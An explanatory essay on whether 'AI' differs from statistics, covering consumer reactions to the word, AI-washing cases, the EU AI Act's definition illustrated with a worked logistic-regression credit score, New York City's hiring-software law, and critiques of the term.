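Shoppers seem to dislike the term "AI". *Adverse impacts of revealing the presence of "Artificial Intelligence (AI)" technology* (Cicek, Gursoy and Lu, 2025) tested the term in descriptions of products and services. More than 1,000 American adults took part, according to Washington State University's *Using the term 'artificial intelligence' in product descriptions reduces purchase intentions*. In one experiment, two groups read descriptions of a smart television that differed only in whether they mentioned artificial intelligence. The group whose description mentioned it was less likely to say it would buy the television.

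The researchers found the same pattern in all eight categories they tested. They attributed it to lower "emotional trust", and found a stronger effect for products that people consider risky, such as cars and tools for diagnosing illness, than for vacuum cleaners. Gursoy told *Fortune* that intentions to buy fell "in every single case", as Rogelberg (2024) reported in *'Why do I need AI in my coffee maker?'*

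Some comparisons replaced "AI-powered" with another phrase instead of leaving it out. Rogelberg gives the alternative as "high tech", while Electronic Specifier's *Why does AI in product descriptions reduce purchase intentions?* gives it as "new technology". Both are vague, positive terms that fit almost any device, so the experiments do not show how shoppers would react to a television "powered by statistics". The experiments also measured what people said they would buy, which may differ from what they actually buy.

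A description that mentions AI can also tell buyers something about the product. Someone who reads that a television uses AI may reasonably suspect that it collects data about viewers and reject it for that reason. The fall in interest would then be a response to information rather than to the word itself. Hollenbeck, in *Disclosing AI Integration in Hospitality Services Can Erode Customer Trust*, describes later research, also involving Gursoy, which found that hotels and restaurants could lose customers' trust by disclosing that they used AI. Because this research concerns disclosure, it is only indirect evidence about the effect of the word.

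A more recent experiment measured behaviour. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, gave 568 people advice from a system with one of several names and recorded how far they followed it. The usual measure is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first expects a share price of $100, is advised $120 and settles on $110 has moved halfway, giving the advice a weight of 0.5. People gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm" than from a "chatbot", both when predicting share prices and when judging romantic attraction. This is not a replication of the television experiment, because "chatbot" describes a particular kind of program, and a person could sensibly doubt that a program built for conversation is good at predicting share prices.

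"AI" can also be the more favourable name. In three experiments, people responded better to a system's mistake when the system was described as "AI" than when it was described as "algorithmic". They saw AI as more complex and able to learn, so they may have found the mistake easier to excuse.

These results may not last. Langer and colleagues first posted their paper in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, when few people had talked to a capable chatbot. The product experiments came later, but the researchers who ran them also expected reactions to change as people learned more about AI. Repeating the comparisons now would show whether reactions have changed.

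### What investors pay for

Companies keep using the word "AI" despite shoppers' doubts, partly because they also have to impress investors. In 2019, the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classified as AI companies and found no evidence that AI was important to the product in about 40% of them. It also reported that start-ups in the AI category raised 15% to 50% more in a funding round than other technology companies.

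Many of the 40% had not lied, since outside analysts had often put them in the category. The funding gap is also weak evidence of the word's effect, because companies that really build AI may need more money for computers and specialists. To isolate that effect, researchers need companies that change only their names.

Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that adopted internet-themed names during the dot-com boom, in 1998 and 1999. In the ten days around each announcement, their shares gained on average about 74% more than expected, whether or not the companies did much business online. This shows how much a fashionable name can be worth in a boom, but the effect of "AI" may not be the same size.

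Regulators have acted against some firms that exploited investors' interest in AI. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a total of $400,000. Delphia had said it used its clients' data in machine learning to choose investments, but the SEC found that it had not. Global Predictions had falsely described itself as the first regulated AI financial adviser.

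A larger case followed in April 2025, when US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. Saniger had raised more than $42 million for the app, which supposedly used AI to complete purchases. Prosecutors said that its automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines placed the orders by hand.

The authorities did not have to decide in either case whether AI is statistics. Delphia did not do the analysis it advertised, and manual ordering is not AI under any definition. An adviser who fitted a regression to clients' data and advertised it as AI would be much harder to prosecute, because Google, for example, lists linear regression as a machine learning model.

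Evidence about pay has the same weakness as the figures on start-ups. The consultancy PwC reported in 2025 that workers with AI skills earned 56% more on average than others in the same occupation. But those workers may know things their colleagues do not, so the figure does not show how much the label "AI" itself adds to pay. A better test would be to advertise the same job under two titles and compare the agreed salaries.

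Companies therefore have reason to say "AI" to investors and talk about picture quality to television buyers. Tyndall similarly changed his description of science to suit whichever rival he was comparing it with.

### From a list of techniques to "infers"

When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, it defined AI by listing techniques in an annex. Software counted as AI if its developers used at least one of them and it could generate outputs such as predictions or decisions for objectives that people had set. The list had three parts:

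- machine learning, including deep learning;
- approaches based on logic and knowledge;
- "statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, search and optimization methods".

Under the Commission's draft, a program that fitted a line to house prices was an AI system. This definition came closer to classifying statistics as AI than to the Royal Statistical Society's later declaration that AI is statistics.

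The Commission said it wanted a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible". A narrow definition would soon become outdated, and companies could avoid it by switching to a technique it did not cover. Critics replied that the list covered so much ordinary software that it hardly defined anything. Lawmakers dropped the list and adopted wording close to a definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

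The final Act covers a "machine-based system" that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", as quoted in ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). The outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and the system may or may not adapt after its release. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, excludes systems that only follow rules written entirely by people.

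"Infers" has another meaning here. Orrick's *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025) explains that, while developers are building a system, machine learning techniques typically let it infer how to generate outputs. The word therefore refers to fitting the model, not to running it or drawing conclusions about a population.

The Commission approved draft guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and issued the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) formally on 29 July. The February guidelines put four kinds of system outside the Act:

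- systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, which includes descriptive statistics, hypothesis tests and charts;
- classical heuristics, such as a chess program that relies on fixed rules of thumb;
- simple prediction systems, such as a shop's program that forecasts tomorrow's sales from the average of past days.

The Commission accepted that a program of the last kind might technically use machine learning, but excluded it because a basic statistical rule would perform as well.

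The European Commission's guidelines give "linear or logistic regression methods" as examples of well-established optimisation methods. A statistician would find this odd, because logistic regression is a model and optimisation is the calculation that finds its parameters. Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* notes that the guidelines accept that these systems can infer but still exclude them from the definition.

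### Is a credit score AI?

Suppose a bank has fitted a logistic regression to its past loans and uses it to estimate the probability *p* that an applicant will default:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = −4 + 5 × *d* + 0.8 × *m*

Here *d* is the share of income the applicant spends on debt repayments, and *m* is the number of payments missed in the past year. For someone who spends 40% of income on repayments and has missed one payment, the right-hand side is −4 + 2 + 0.8 = −1.2, so *p* is about 23%. The bank refuses anyone whose *p* is above 20%.

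Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). Draft guidelines from May 2026 distinguish between assessing creditworthiness (a person's ability and willingness to pay) and expressing it as a numerical score. DLA Piper (2026) explains that a high-risk system may do either or both. If the bank's program qualifies, the bank and its suppliers have duties on documentation, data quality and human oversight. But datalawgy's article *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* points out that only an AI system can be high-risk.

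The wording of the Act suggests that it is:

1. The program runs on a machine and produces each estimate without a person working it out.
2. The numbers −4, 5 and 0.8 came from data on past loans, so the system inferred how to turn an application into an output.
3. The output is a prediction, and it influences whether somebody gets a loan.
4. The parameters stay fixed after the program's release, but the Act does not require them to change.

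The guidelines make this less certain. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal blog post, interprets the passage on regression as meaning that such methods could fall outside the Act, which might exempt many credit scores. It also says the guidelines' examples "appear to lack an obvious underlying logic". The guidelines treat long-established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, and lenders have used logistic regression for decades.

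The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) reads the same passage more narrowly, arguing that the Commission excluded logistic regression only when people use it for mathematical optimisation. Orrick gives the example of a telecommunications program that allocates bandwidth. The bank's program predicts how people will behave, so on ICCL's reading it remains an AI system.

ICCL has the better argument. The program does more than predict the average default rate for everyone, so the exclusion for simple predictions does not fit it. It would also be strange for lawmakers to list credit scoring as high-risk and then exempt one of its standard methods. The age of a method is a poor test because neural networks are about as old as logistic regression. Frank Rosenblatt published his perceptron, an early neural network that learned from examples, in 1958, the same year as Cox's paper on logistic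 regression.

Nobody has settled the question authoritatively. The European Commission says in *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* that its guidelines are not binding and that it will update them as needed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act definitively. Banks may have more time to prepare, because the European Parliament and Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act's duties for high-risk systems, the first of which would start on 2 December 2027.

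Suppose a loan officer had instead chosen −4, 5 and 0.8 from experience and typed them into a spreadsheet. Every applicant would get the same score as before, but the spreadsheet would probably not be an AI system under the Act, because people would have written all its rules. The Act therefore separates programs by where their numbers came from, which is also how most people separate machine learning from ordinary programming. It does not separate machine learning from statistics, since it would treat a statistician's fitted regression and a one-neuron network the same way.

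### New York's rule for hiring software

New York City avoided much of this difficulty by naming statistics in its 2021 law on hiring software. The law covers tools that produce a score, classification or recommendation and are derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". Employers who use such a tool to "substantially assist or replace" their judgement must have it independently audited for bias, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

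The city's 2023 rules define all four terms as a single group of techniques. A technique belongs to the group if it produces a prediction or classification and a computer at least partly chooses the inputs, their weights or other parameters to improve accuracy. An employer who fits a logistic regression to past hiring data is therefore using a covered technique, even if the employer calls it statistics. The definition does not cover a manager's own decision to count experience twice as much as education.

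An earlier draft also required developers to have refined the model through cross-validation or with separate training and test data. Hu and colleagues use a similar criterion when they count a regression with a cross-validated penalty as machine learning. The city dropped this requirement, under which an employer could have avoided an audit by testing its model less carefully.

The law had a limited effect even though it covered a broad list of techniques. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found that only 18 had published an audit. The others may not have broken the law, because employers could decide for themselves whether a tool "substantially" assisted their judgement. That condition probably mattered more than whether the tool was AI or statistics.

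### Whether "AI" refers to anything in particular

Jordan objects that the name "AI" draws attention away from useful engineering, and Bender that it was marketing from the start. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, make a more basic objection, that "AI" has no single, coherent referent. They separate three problems:

- People use the word for different things, such as a method, a chatbot, a research programme, a data centre or a future superintelligence, often without noticing the switch.
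- There are no agreed criteria for what qualifies as AI.
- The systems may have no common nature, because history and commerce grouped them together.

In one of their examples, technology executives defend the energy use of new data centres by promising that AI will help solve climate change. But the programs most useful for modelling the climate or monitoring wildlife tend to be small predictive ones, while much of the construction is for large language models. Calling both "AI" lets executives use the benefits of the small programs to justify the energy used by the large models.

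Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that the word carries prestige and suggests intelligence or independence, even when it is unclear what the word describes. The experiments on wording partly support them. People reacted to the name, but not always favourably, so its prestige depends on the audience and the task.

Their strongest conclusion is that if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policies meant to govern it will necessarily fail. They point out that South Korea and Kazakhstan define AI by its imitation of human thought, while the EU and the US stress autonomy. But laws often govern mixed categories. "Vehicle" covers bicycles and lorries, which have little in common mechanically, and legislators set different rules for each. The EU similarly attaches the heaviest duties to particular uses of AI, such as credit scoring. The bank's case shows that a vague definition causes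 uncertainty about borderline cases, which is a smaller problem than certain failure.

The objection that "AI" lacks a single referent and agreed criteria would also apply to "statistics". People use that word for a discipline, a set of methods and a table of figures, and statisticians disagree about whether it includes cleaning data. Replacing "AI" with "statistics" would therefore not resolve the objection.

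Luccioni and LaCroix instead want people to name the technique, because a large language model and a small boosted-tree model can both help detect breast cancer but use very different amounts of resources. They suggest that legislators who fear narrow terms will soon be out of date follow the example of the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which came with regular scientific reviews so that governments could amend it. They also cite laws aimed at one application, such as a British law against models that generate child sexual abuse material.

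In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Schufa, a German agency that calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. The Court held that if a lender relies heavily on such a score, calculating it is itself an automated decision, which gives the person rights under the General Data Protection Regulation. The relevant article does not mention AI, so those rights are the same whether the score comes from a neural network, a logistic regression or a loan officer's spreadsheet.
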